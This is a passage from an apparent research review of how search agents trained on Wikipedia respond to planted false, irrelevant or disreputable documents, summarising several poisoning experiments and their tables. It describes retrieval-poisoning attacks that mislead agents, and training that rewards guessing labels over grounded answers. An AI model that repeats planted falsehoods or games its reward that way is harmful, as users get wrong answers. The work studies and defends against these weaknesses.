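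There are some reasons to expect the broader rule. The software puts web results between the same information tags as Wikipedia passages, and those tags were the most constant feature of the training text. In the puzzle experiment, successful runs learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. One run never tried the other tool for one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

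The readers in Chen and colleagues' study also behaved the same way on unfamiliar questions. They were trained on Natural Questions and tested on trivia questions from TriviaQA, each with one altered passage. The reader trained with one passage per question had a memorisation ratio of 22.9%, compared with 6.9% for the reader trained with 100. But the passages still came from Wikipedia, so the test doesn't show whether this behaviour transfers to new sources. The premise remains an assumption without tests of trained agents on other kinds of text, such as experiments with live search and planted falsehoods.

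### Why high trust in training is not itself a fault

Even if all five premises hold, high trust is the correct response to the training environment, because an agent that rejected more of Wiki-18 would give more wrong answers there. The objection is that training differs from use, and it holds only if *r* is below the break-even point for at least some of the web pages the agent reads. The audits of search results do not measure this. If 85% of relevant claims on the web matched the truth, accepting everything would still beat checking everything under the illustrative numbers, where the break-even point is 0.72.

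However, the average can hide a loss. Suppose half of the claims come from sources with *r* = 0.97 and half from sources with *r* = 0.6. An agent that accepts everything is right 78.5% of the time. One that checks only the weaker sources is right 80% of the time, a gain of just 1.5 points, because the memory it falls back on is right only 30% of the time. If its fallback were right 80% of the time, checking the weaker sources would raise its accuracy to 87.5%. Accepting everything therefore loses little accuracy when the agent has no good alternative to the page, and much more when it knows the answer or can find a better source.

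## How Wikipedia-trained agents behave on live search and on unreliable sources

The clean-training argument assumes that an agent carries its habits from Wikipedia to other text. Wikipedia-trained agents did well when researchers connected them to Google. In tests that controlled document quality, they did badly when the documents were false or irrelevant. These results do not conflict, because nobody counted the bad pages in the Google tests.

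### Live search

Song and colleagues trained R1-Searcher entirely on Wikipedia, then tested it with Google on Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-step questions. To answer who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded, for example, the agent has to find the year, 1812, and then the president, James Madison. Song and colleagues report an 18.2% improvement over the same agent with its Wikipedia index. This appears to be a relative gain, because the agent scored 52.8% with the index, or 66 questions, and a rise to 78 questions is a gain of 18.2%. By the same arithmetic, its 11.4% lead over Search-o1, a prompted agent built on a 32-billion-parameter model, is eight questions.

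In a later paper, *R1-Searcher++*, Song and colleagues tested three agents with live web search. The R1-Searcher++ agent is a successor to R1-Searcher that gets extra reward for reaching a right answer with fewer searches. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct on two question sets, Bamboogle and FRAMES. There is no Wikipedia result for FRAMES to compare with.

| Agent | Bamboogle, Wikipedia index | Bamboogle, Google | FRAMES, Google |
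|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 56.0 | 67.2 | 36.0 |
| R1-Searcher | 54.4 | 68.8 | 38.0 |
| R1-Searcher++ | 59.2 | 76.0 | 39.0 |

All three agents scored 11 to 17 points higher on Bamboogle when they searched Google, which is newer and covers far more than a 2019 copy of Wikipedia. The two older agents also searched less. Search-R1's average fell from 3.25 searches per question to 1.92, and R1-Searcher's fell from 2.17 to 1.72. They may have found the answer sooner, or they may have settled for the first plausible answer. The averages are consistent with either explanation.

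In both tests, GPT-4o-mini summarised each web page and the agents read only the summary, because full pages were too long. A summary in a model's even prose probably looks more like a Wikipedia passage than the original page did, and it may omit the advertisements, byline and date that could have made a reader doubt the page. The summariser may also drop a doubtful claim, or repeat it without the context that made it doubtful. The scores therefore depend on both the agent and the summariser.

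The questions are a bigger limitation. Many pages give the year Citibank was founded, and hardly anyone has a reason to publish a wrong one. Suppose 95% of the relevant claims in search results for such questions are right. An agent that accepted every claim would get about six of the 125 questions wrong because of false pages, so even perfect scepticism would add only five points to its score. Google's better coverage added two or three times that. Both careful and credulous agents would therefore be expected to score high on short factual questions with good search results.

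Song and colleagues did not study or report how many retrieved pages contained a wrong answer or how often an agent repeated one. *R1-Searcher++* justifies training the model to memorise retrieved information by calling that information "entirely correct", which is nearly true of the Wikipedia index it uses.

### How DeepStress controls the documents

An experimenter who wants to know how an agent treats bad documents has to know which documents are bad. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) arranged this by replacing the search engine with a language model, Gemma 4 31B. Each time the agent sends a query, Gemma writes a single document of about 100 words, with a title and a web address. Rousseau and colleagues control three properties of it:

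- Trustworthiness is whether the source looks credible. A disreputable document gets an address from a public list of fake and misleading sites, and Gemma writes it as clickbait, but with correct facts.
- Relevance is whether the document addresses the query. An irrelevant document is a true one written for a different question.
- Factuality is whether the claims are true. Gemma writes true documents from the evidence supplied with the dataset, and false ones under an instruction to introduce severe errors.

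For a query about Debussy's use of orchestral colour, the disreputable document begins "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game" but describes his innovations correctly. The false one states in a sober tone that he was a 17th-century Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord.

Rousseau and colleagues took 200 questions each from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus, whose much harder questions give several clues to one obscure answer. They set one property at a time to 100%, 50% or 0% and kept the other two at 100%, which makes seven conditions. Running twelve systems on every question in each condition took 33,600 runs, each limited to 100 searches. A run could end in a correct answer, a wrong answer, an abstention, an exhausted search limit or a missing answer tag. GPT-4.1 judged the runs that produced an answer.

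Three people checked a sample of 50 documents. Their judgements matched the intended trustworthiness in 96.4% of cases and the intended factuality in 85.5%. Most mismatches came from supposedly true documents in which a checker found something wrong. The checkers judged supposedly false documents to be false in 30 of 31 cases, so the false condition is more dependable than the true one.

Besides Search-R1, the systems included AutoRefine, a 3-billion-parameter agent that summarizes the evidence after each search, and the 7-billion-parameter version of ASearcher meant for a local text collection. Rousseau and colleagues trained another agent, SpiqaDR, to search machine-learning papers. They ran DR-Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained to write long reports with citations, both with and without its written reasoning. The remaining six systems were OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini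 models, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers for seven of the twelve systems. The remainder in each cell consists of abstentions, exhausted searches and missing tags. The 95% intervals for the larger percentages extend four or five points either way.

| System | All documents good | All disreputable but true | All irrelevant | All false |
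|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 80.2 / 19.5 | 79.0 / 21.0 | 14.5 / 79.2 | 10.5 / 89.5 |
| AutoRefine | 67.4 / 14.4 | 70.2 / 16.0 | 7.1 / 31.1 | 6.5 / 65.0 |
| ASearcher | 16.5 / 41.5 | 17.8 / 44.0 | 7.0 / 42.8 | 11.5 / 45.8 |
| SpiqaDR | 61.0 / 30.5 | 63.7 / 29.8 | 4.5 / 52.2 | 4.8 / 79.8 |
| DR-Tulu | 59.8 / 28.4 | 40.9 / 20.5 | 11.6 / 33.8 | 11.1 / 59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71.0 / 15.0 | 62.0 / 15.5 | 31.2 / 24.8 | 29.0 / 26.0 |
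| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2 / 3.8 | 33.0 / 4.0 | 24.0 / 5.2 | 24.2 / 8.2 |

ASearcher's results are hard to interpret because it failed to close its answer tag in 42% of runs even when every document was good. This formatting problem may hide how the documents affected its answers.

### Disreputable sources with true claims

Search-R1 answered 80.2% of questions correctly when every source looked reputable, 78.2% when half did and 79.0% when none did. It almost never abstained in any condition. AutoRefine and SpiqaDR were just as steady.

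Since the documents were still true, none of this did any harm. Search-R1 was the most accurate of the twelve systems when every source was disreputable. GPT-5-mini at high effort kept looking for something better and used up its 100 searches in 62.7% of runs, compared with 32.0% when the sources looked good. At low effort it abstained more often, 22.5% of the time instead of 14.0%. At both settings it passed up correct answers in documents it had retrieved. This caution would help with real clickbait sites, which are presumably often wrong, but in DeepStress they were always right. The condition tests whether an agent reacts to cues about source quality, and Search-R1 did not.

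Search-R1 may not have seen all of the cues, because Rousseau and colleagues formatted the documents the way each agent expects, and Search-R1's passages normally come without a web address. The clickbait prose, however, was in the text.

Two side analyses suggest that Search-R1 disregarded the cues rather than noticing them and proceeding anyway. Rousseau and colleagues used a language model to check 15,400 steps of the systems' reasoning for concerns about document quality, and found almost none from Search-R1 or AutoRefine. The GPT-5 systems and DR-Tulu also changed their queries when sources looked bad, naming a particular site more often and adding words such as "official" slightly more often. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what drives a model's answer, and OpenAI provides only summaries of it, so the comparison with the GPT-5 systems is rough.

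Most of DR-Tulu's drop from 59.8% to 40.9% comes from missing answer tags, which rose from 10.8% to 34.6%, rather than from caution.

### Irrelevant documents

When every document was irrelevant, Search-R1's wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. It used up its searches in 6.2% of runs and never abstained. SpiqaDR abstained in 38.0% of runs, and GPT-5-mini at low effort in 44.0%. At high effort, GPT-5-mini used up its searches in 70.0% of runs.

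The documents contained no false claims, so Search-R1's wrong answers here don't show that it trusts false claims. Without a search tool, Search-R1 answered 32% of the HotpotQA questions and none of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, an average of 16%. With irrelevant documents, its average was 14.5%. The documents barely reduced what it could recall, but it still gave an answer when it had nothing to base one on, a behavior that training on Wiki-18 rewards.

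The prompt also affects how often an agent abstains. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) deleted the evidence for a set of questions from Wiki-18 and ran Search-R1 on what was left. It abstained on 0.2% of the questions with its usual prompt and on 36.6% with a prompt that allowed abstention, so training had not removed its ability to abstain. But with the second prompt it also abstained on 30.2% of the same questions when the evidence was still there. The prompt made the agent more reluctant to answer in general and only slightly better at telling when it had no evidence.

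True documents can reduce accuracy more when they are closely related to the question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted factual documents that answer a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 model-benchmark pairings. The irrelevant documents in DeepStress belong to unrelated questions and are easier to dismiss.

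### False documents

With only false documents, Search-R1 was right in 10.5% of runs and wrong in the other 89.5%, the highest share of wrong answers among the twelve systems. Several other agents did worse with false documents than with irrelevant ones, evidently because a false document on the right subject is harder to reject. SpiqaDR abstained in 38.0% of runs with irrelevant documents but only 15.2% with false ones, and DR-Tulu's wrong answers rose from 33.8% to 59.1%.

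Rousseau and colleagues did not record whether a wrong answer came from the document, so the 89.5% is not an adoption rate. Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway, because Search-R1 could not answer any BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly from memory. Without true documents, it was bound to get nearly all of them wrong unless it abstained.

HotpotQA gives a better idea of the harm, provided one allows for memory, since models can answer many of the questions unaided. GPT-5-mini at medium effort got 66% right with no documents and 60% when every document was false, so the second score alone would overstate its resistance to false documents. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that nobody should use HotpotQA to evaluate search agents without a no-document baseline. They also point out that a model that answers correctly despite false evidence may have seen the benchmark in training.

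The published figures give a rough lower bound on how many correct answers Search-R1 lost to false documents. It answered 64 of the 200 HotpotQA questions correctly without searching. With false documents, it answered 42 questions correctly across both question sets. Even if all 42 were on HotpotQA, it lost at least 22 of the 64, about a third. GPT-5-mini at medium effort lost 11 of 131, less than a tenth. Part of the difference may be that the smaller model was less confident in its correct answers to begin with. Random variation between runs also affects both counts.

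Search-R1 answered correctly in 14.5% of runs with irrelevant documents and in 10.5% with false ones, and the 95% intervals overlap. Most of its fall from 80% therefore comes from losing the true evidence, and only a small part from being misled out of answers it already knew. The falsehoods were not subtle, and some of the people who checked the documents could recognise the errors if they knew the subject. Wu and colleagues found that models accept modest errors more readily than absurd ones, so subtler documents might have done more harm.

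Distrusting the documents would not have been enough, because the agent knew so little on its own. *SOAR* (2026) reports that when Search-R1 was trained with some of its evidence replaced by misleading text, it relied less on its sources and its rate of fabricated answers rose from 16.1% to 18.2%.

DeepStress also doesn't test false documents from disreputable sources. Rousseau and colleagues varied one property at a time, so the false documents all came from sources that looked reputable, and the documents from disreputable sources were all true. Believing the false documents therefore didn't necessarily show miscalibrated trust. A test of whether an agent's trust follows the reliability of its sources would make the disreputable documents false more often than the reputable ones, then check whether the agent learned or already knew to treat them differently. The simulator could run this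 test, but the published experiment didn't include it.

### A mixture of true and false documents

When half the documents were false, Search-R1 answered 51.0% of the questions correctly. An agent that searches repeatedly has an advantage here. The true documents all rest on the same evidence and nothing makes the false ones agree, so the answer that appears most often is probably correct.

An agent that read one document and believed it would score about halfway between its score with all true documents and its score with all false ones. This is a rough measure because many of the questions need more than one document, but it distinguishes the systems quite well.

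| System | Halfway point | Actual score with half the documents false |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
| AutoRefine | 37.0 | 36.0 |
| SpiqaDR | 32.9 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 53.3 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 55.8 | 68.2 |

The two GPT-5 systems beat the yardstick by 12 or 13 points and Search-R1 beat it by about 6, but the two 3-billion-parameter agents did not beat it. Search-R1 may have compared some sources, but it generally made few searches and had little to compare. GPT-5-mini at high effort fell 3 points short of its own halfway point because it ran out of searches in more than half of its runs.

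Each search in DeepStress returns one document, so an agent never sees a true and a false claim side by side. Search-R1 was trained with three passages per query. A real results page might make a contradiction easier to spot, or it might repeat the same false claim in several results.

### The reliability-aware score

Plain accuracy treats a wrong answer and an abstention as equally bad. Rousseau and colleagues wanted a score that credits caution when the evidence is poor. They first calculate the reliability ρ of a condition by multiplying the shares of documents that were trustworthy, relevant and factual. The reliability-aware score (RAS) for one run is then

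$$\mathrm{RAS} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 1-\rho & \text{if the agent abstains or runs out of searches,} \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong or has no answer tag.} \end{cases}$$

If every document is good, ρ is 1 and the reward for abstaining is 0. If half are false, the reward for abstaining is about 0.5. If every document fails on any one property, ρ is 0 and the reward for abstaining is the same as for a correct answer.

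This scoring builds in a judgement about what an agent should do for its user. Because trustworthiness is one of the factors, an agent that refuses to answer from a true but disreputable page gets full marks, as does one that uses the page and answers correctly. Rousseau and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody should have to rely on a source that looks unreliable, though a user who needed the answer might disagree. An agent that always abstained would also score 1 at zero quality. Running 100 searches without a result earns as much as saying "I don't know" after one, although Rousseau and colleagues mention that the 100 searches could be given a lower score.

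Averaged over the three zero-quality conditions, Search-R1 was correct in 35% of runs and had a RAS of 0.37, so it got almost no credit for caution. The GPT-5 systems scored much higher, but their published scores are inconsistent with their published outcomes. GPT-5-nano at low effort has a published RAS of 0.83, but it gave wrong answers in 35% of these runs, each worth 0, so its score can be at most 0.65. GPT-5-mini at low effort has a published score of 0.90, but the maximum possible given its outcomes is 0.78. The order of these systems and Search-R1 stays the same, but the outcome shares are the safer figures.

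Rousseau and colleagues also ran untrained Qwen2.5 models. The 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version was correct in 29% of the zero-quality runs, fewer than Search-R1, but it declined to answer more often. Its RAS was 0.42 in one of the paper's tables and 0.45 in another.

Two further measures account for the tokens and searches an agent uses. Each generated token counts as 1 unit, each token read as 0.25 and each search as 500. Tokens per correctness divides the total units by the number of correct answers, and CoPRAS divides them by the total RAS. At zero quality, Search-R1 used 14,900 units per correct answer. GPT-5-mini used 7,300 at low effort and 205,400 at high effort, so persisting in a search that cannot succeed uses a great many units. The high-effort system scores far better on CoPRAS, at 58,000, because that measure gives credit for the fruitless searches.

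### False passages planted in Wiki-18

DeepStress uses only synthetic documents, whereas Yang and colleagues kept Search-R1's own search environment and added false passages to Wiki-18. They took 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each with a known Wikipedia passage that states the answer. For each question, a language model wrote a short claim with a plausible wrong answer and no supporting detail, then paraphrased it up to eight times. The corpus still contained the original passage with the right answer.

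For questions an agent answered correctly on the clean corpus, they measured how often it switched to the planted answer. This resembles the override rate, except that the agent's original answer could come from searching as well as from memory. The table shows this rate for each agent, as a percentage.

| Agent | One planted passage | Three | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 46.0 | 63.3 | 69.1 |
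| R1-Searcher | 33.3 | 54.2 | 61.9 |
| AutoRefine, from the base model | 40.5 | 57.2 | 59.8 |
| ReSearch | 43.5 | 64.5 | 68.9 |
| ZeroSearch | 53.0 | 69.6 | 72.9 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.9 | 57.2 | 58.8 |

The untrained model was already easy to mislead, and R1-Searcher was better at resisting a single planted passage. Search-R1 answered only 26.3% of the questions correctly on the clean corpus, so its rates are based on about 290 questions.

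A search agent can accept a false answer from planted passages without checking it, or search again but only for support for that answer. Search-R1 was asked when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. That person was William Randolph Hearst, who entered it in 1887. The agent's first query returned three planted passages that gave the year as 1890, and it answered 1890 without looking Hearst up. When asked who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile, it ran a second search, but for the name in the planted passages. It found that this man was a songwriter for Carlile and gave his name, but the right answer was his twin brother.

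Yang and colleagues also planted true claims, worded like the false ones except for the answer. Eight of these raised Search-R1's accuracy from about 26% to about 56%. Search-R1 accepted bare claims whether they were right or wrong, and in both cases it stopped after about 1.9 searches instead of 2.5. To tell true claims from false ones, it would have had to find the original article.

Yang and colleagues trained their own agent with Search-R1's recipe and split its results by whether it had retrieved the original passage. With eight planted passages, the agent switched to the false answer in 33.7% of cases when it had seen the original and in 81.9% when it had not. They conclude that the agent fails mainly because of what it retrieves, and less because of how it weighs the evidence. The split exaggerates the role of retrieval if the questions on which the agent found the original were also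 easier.

In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues required Search-R1 to search at least three times and kept the retriever from returning the same passage twice. With one planted passage, Search-R1 then switched on 20.2% of questions, compared with 40.3% when only the rule against repeats applied. Half of what looked like trust in a single false passage therefore came from stopping too soon. With eight planted passages, the extra searches only reduced switching from 64.4% to 55.5%. Search-R1 retrieved the original passage about twice as often as before, but in some of those cases it still gave the answer that most of the passages supported.

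## Whether the Wikipedia corpus is what causes the trust

Search-R1 and similar agents were trained on Wikipedia and readily accept false claims, but they may have been credulous before that training. There is good experimental evidence that the training environment affects how much an agent relies on retrieved text. Hardly anyone has directly tested the narrower claim that clean text in particular makes an agent credulous, and the results of the closest experiments are mixed.

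### Training with better and worse search engines

The best evidence for the broad claim comes from a follow-up to Search-R1, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with PPO on Wiki-18 and changed only the search engine. The four engines were one that returned random passages, BM25 (a standard keyword method), the dense retriever E5 with exact search, and E5 with a faster approximate search that misses some matches. The table gives averages over seven question sets for agents that used the same engine in training and testing. Recall measures how often the engine finds the needed text.

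| Search engine | Recall | Exact match | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 | Stop searching |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | Search more and more often |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 | Search sparingly |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 | Search sparingly |

The agent given random passages soon stopped using the search tool, which never helped, and its score of 0.241 came from memory. The agent with BM25 sent more queries to make up for weak results. Agents with better search results scored higher, even where the usual order of the engines reversed. On HotpotQA, BM25 had better recall than approximate E5 (0.273 vs. 0.237), and its agent also scored higher (0.404 vs. 0.372).

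Jin and colleagues then switched search engines after training. The agents still worked well, and their scores depended far more on the engine used at test time than on the one used in training. On Bamboogle, the three agents trained with BM25 or E5 averaged 0.277 when they searched with BM25, 0.429 with exact E5 and 0.528 with Google. On a sample from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, moving from exact E5 to Google raised the average from 0.259 to 0.582. When both used Google on Bamboogle, the agent trained with BM25 scored 0.496 and the one trained with exact E5 scored 0.560, a difference of eight questions.

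An agent learns from experience how much to use its search tool, but this study varied the relevance of the passages and never their truth. All four engines searched the same encyclopedia, so the random passages were as accurate as the relevant ones. The agents learned whether searching was worth the effort, not whether to believe the answers they found. The transfer test also left out the agent trained on random passages, so nobody knows whether it would have started searching again with a working engine, or how it would have treated the results.

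### Training with misleading text

One small experiment did vary whether the evidence was true. The training method in *SOAR* makes an agent keep recalled and retrieved information separate, and the researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft who developed it tested how well it withstands bad training data. In 5% of the training samples, all obscure questions that the model could answer from memory, they replaced the correct evidence with misleading text. They trained several agents on the altered data, including Search-R1.

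A judge model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then read the agents' work on the test questions and decided whether the reasoning or the final answer depended on facts in the retrieved passages, regardless of whether the answer was right. Search-R1's ungrounded rate rose from 16.1% to 18.2%, and the rates for two other agents, AutoRefine and IKEA, rose by 1.5 and 1.8 points. Search-R1's average exact-match score fell from 0.415 to 0.376. The accuracy figures match those of the 7-billion-parameter agents elsewhere in the paper, while the ungrounded rates match those of the 3-billion-parameter agents, so the drop in accuracy and the rise in ungrounded rate probably belong to different models.

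A little false text in training made the agents rely slightly less on what they retrieved, which fits the clean-training argument. But the experiment's design encouraged this result. The model already knew the answers to the corrupted questions, so the easiest way to earn the reward was to ignore the passage and answer from memory. The researchers did not check whether the retrained agents had become better at rejecting false passages. The agents did become less accurate on ordinary questions, which suggests that they trusted retrieved text less without learning when to distrust it.

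### Too much trust in text and too much reliance on memory

*SOAR* argues that search agents have almost the opposite problem to trusting retrieved text too much. It argues that the reward cannot distinguish a correct answer the agent found from one it remembered, so training encourages the agent to use memory as a shortcut. The paper's judge found ungrounded reasoning behind 7.57% of Search-R1's correct answers and 24.14% of its wrong ones.

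The gaps that Zhao and colleagues found in Wiki-18 reward guessing, and defective training questions may do the same. *SearchGym* (2026) reports that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model audited Search-R1's training questions and flagged 20.64% of them as defective. Some ask about a fact that changes from year to year without naming the year, so their gold answer is right for only one of those years. According to *SearchGym*, such questions encourage an agent to disregard the documents and invent an answer that matches the label. This can work only if the invented answer sometimes matches, which might happen when the model remembers the older answer from pre-training.

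An agent can have both faults. Credulity affects what it does when the search results contain an answer, while reliance on memory matters most when they don't. Suppose the results contain an answer to 85% of questions and the agent accepts it 98% of the time. If it guesses in all other cases, about 17% of its answers will be ungrounded (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.02). So an agent that believes nearly everything it reads could produce a figure like the one in *SOAR*. In the tests by Rousseau and colleagues, Search-R1 likewise gave mostly wrong answers both when the documents were false and when they were irrelevant.

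In one case, Yang and colleagues, who planted false passages in Wiki-18, removed the evidence for the childhood nickname that the American football player Colin Kaepernick preferred. An agent they had trained with an exact-match reward guessed, making up a plausible nickname. If a planted passage had supplied one, the agent might well have repeated that instead.

An agent that believes a false page and one that invents an answer both answer without enough evidence, but fixing one fault can worsen the other. Teaching an agent to prefer its memory protects it from some false pages but leads it to invent more answers. Rewarding it for staying close to the retrieved text reduces invention but may make it more likely to believe false pages.

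### Agents compared with the models they came from

If training on a clean corpus makes agents credulous, an agent should accept false claims more often than the model it started from. Comparing the published Search-R1 agent with an untrained model is an imperfect test because their prompts also differ. Yang and colleagues therefore trained three instruction-tuned models with an exact-match reward and the unaltered Wiki-18. The table shows the percentage of the time each model switched from a right answer to the planted one, before and after this training.

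| Model | One planted passage, before | After | Eight planted passages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 40.7 | 42.7 | 62.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 41.9 | 35.2 | 58.8 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37.3 | 33.8 | 70.0 | 66.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies deference to repeated claims. The table supports this for the two Qwen models with eight planted passages, where the rate rose by 9 points. But Llama's rate fell by 3 points, and with a single planted passage, two of the three models became harder to mislead. Most of the differences could also be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, the rate with eight passages was between 63% and 69%. The trained agents answer more questions correctly to begin with, so the rates before and after training cover different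 questions.

Part of the rise in the Qwen models may come from lost abstentions rather than stronger belief. When Yang and colleagues deleted the evidence for a question, the untrained Qwen models abstained 36% and 49% of the time, compared with only 5% for Llama. After training, all three almost always answered. A model that abstains cannot repeat a planted answer, so the Qwen models had more of this protection to lose than Llama did. One result counts against this explanation. A prompt that allowed abstention made the published Search-R1 agent abstain far more often, but eight planted passages still misled it about as often (66.0%, compared with 64.4% without the prompt).

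Even a clear rise would show only the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole. Attributing it to clean text would require a comparison with training on text that contains falsehoods. Yang and colleagues ran something close to this comparison, training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on altered versions of Wiki-18, with planted false claims in roughly a fifth of the episodes. The model's switching rate was 45.4% with one planted passage and 69.4% with eight, no better than after training on clean text. However, the run also changed the reward, penalising wrong answers and giving extra credit for retrieving the original article, so it does not isolate the effect of the corpus.

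The rate with eight passages fell to about 29% only when the model first imitated worked examples of an agent that searches past the false claims. This fits what Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found with their keys and hammers, where reinforcement learning could not teach an action the model hardly ever tried. The result also counts against the simplest version of the clean-training argument, that adding falsehoods to the corpus would be enough to produce a sceptical agent. Clean text could still do harm by weakening the habit of checking in a model that already has it.

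### Credulity in general-purpose models

Models that never went through Search-R1's training are often just as easy to mislead. In *DRNoise*, Nie, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five general-purpose models on 100 invented research tasks. In one task, the agent has to find which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate expiry dates and shipping records, which together point to a company called Brindle Components. A second set of records, from accounts payable and the gate log, points to the same company.

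Nie and colleagues then added one document to the collection, a short trade-publication review that names Orison Fabrication instead. They left the question and all the truthful records unchanged. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved without and with the false document. The last column gives the share of previously solved tasks on which the model switched to the planted answer. All figures are averages of three runs.

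| Model | Solved without the false document | Solved with it | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 points in the four models that could do the tasks. It fell less in Qwen3-32B, but that model had solved too few tasks to begin with for the smaller drop to mean much.

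Nie and colleagues looked more closely at one run of GPT-5.4. In every task it retrieved the false document and at least one truthful record, but it searched less than before, an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1. The share of tasks in which it collected a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. It had a complete set in only 10 of the 68 tasks where it switched to the planted answer. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false document, it solved 91 of the 100 tasks. GPT-5.4 could usually tell that the document was wrong if it had the evidence, but it stopped searching too soon. But in two of three transcripts that the researchers examined in detail, it repeated the false answer even after retrieving records that refuted it.

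GPT-5.4 switched less often when the false claim came from an anonymous forum post (54.3% of the tasks) than when it came from the trade review (84.0%) or an official audit report (82.7%). The forum post was also worded more tentatively, which may explain part of the difference.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, found a similar collapse in slightly older models. They generated small imitation webs with thousands of linked articles and placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7% and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. The models could search without limit, but GPT-5 made barely more tool calls per question with the false article (6.6) than without it (6.5). People who tried a small sample of the questions got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it. In a broader test, Yang, Song and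 colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found that 14 general models adopted 68% of the plausible false answers planted in web search results.

These results show that a model can be highly credulous without training on Wiki-18. They leave open whether some training in search is needed, because companies seldom publish how they train their models, and some of these may have been trained with search tools. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a single planted passage misled the small open models on 37% to 42% of the questions they had answered correctly, even before the models had any training as search agents. Clean training may add to this credulity, but it did not cause all of it.

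### Size, reward, instruction tuning and software

Most published Wikipedia-trained agents are small, so comparing them with a large commercial model mixes the effects of size and training. Size alone does not explain why they trust retrieved text. With eight planted passages, the untrained Qwen2.5 model switched to the false answer on 61% of questions at 7 billion parameters and 63% at 32 billion. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, larger models usually did better. Gemma 4 adopted 78.9% of plausible false answers at 12 billion parameters and 66.0% at 31 billion. Larger models also know more, so they may do better because they recall the facts more reliably, rather than because they doubt the source more.

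Another possible cause of the trust is an outcome reward, which gives no credit for abstaining, whatever the corpus. Yang and colleagues tracked how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained during such training on questions whose evidence they had deleted. The rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps. But the reward seems to explain the drop in abstention better than the belief in false claims. When Yang and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong answers from their full training method, abstention fell from about 38% to 21%, while the switching rate with eight planted passages stayed at about 29%.

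Jin and colleagues tried a reward that also gave partial credit for retrieving a passage containing the gold answer, even if the agent's own answer was wrong. With PPO, it lowered the 7-billion-parameter agent's average score from 0.434 to 0.419 and the 3-billion-parameter agent's from 0.389 to 0.340. They measured only accuracy, so the effect on trust is unknown. This reward might make agents more credulous, since it credits them for finding an answer in the text and not for checking it.

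Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests and may also teach it to go along with the text it receives. With eight planted passages, the version of AutoRefine trained from a base model switched on 59.8% of questions, and the version trained from an instruction-tuned model switched on 72.2%. That gap is larger than any change in the table of models before and after reinforcement learning, though it comes from a single pair of agents. Li and colleagues also saw heavier reliance on documents in post-trained Llama models. Shah and Ozgur suggest, but did not test, that instruction tuning or training on human feedback teaches models to read the top result and then answer.

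The software around a model also changes how easily it is misled. Nie and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in a second agent framework, MiroFlow, and its accuracy fell by 48 points instead of 66. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of tasks it solved despite the false document from 12 to 28. Two prompts that specifically told it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised that number to 67 and 64. Those prompts practically describe the trap, so they are not a fair test of a defence, but they show that the model could check when told what to check.

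Search-R1's limit on the number of searches matters little. When Yang and colleagues raised it from four to eight, the agent still made only about two searches per question with eight planted passages, and its switching rate went from 69.1% to 66.2%. It stops before reaching the limit because it has found an answer.

### Agents trained on the live web

If training on clean text makes agents trust what they retrieve, agents trained on the live web should trust it less. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, compared 7-billion-parameter agents of both kinds on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks. Among those trained on static text, R1-Searcher answered 40.8% correctly and Search-R1 50.9%. Among those trained with live search, DeepResearcher answered 56.6% correctly, ASearcher 57.6% and WebSailor 66.8%.

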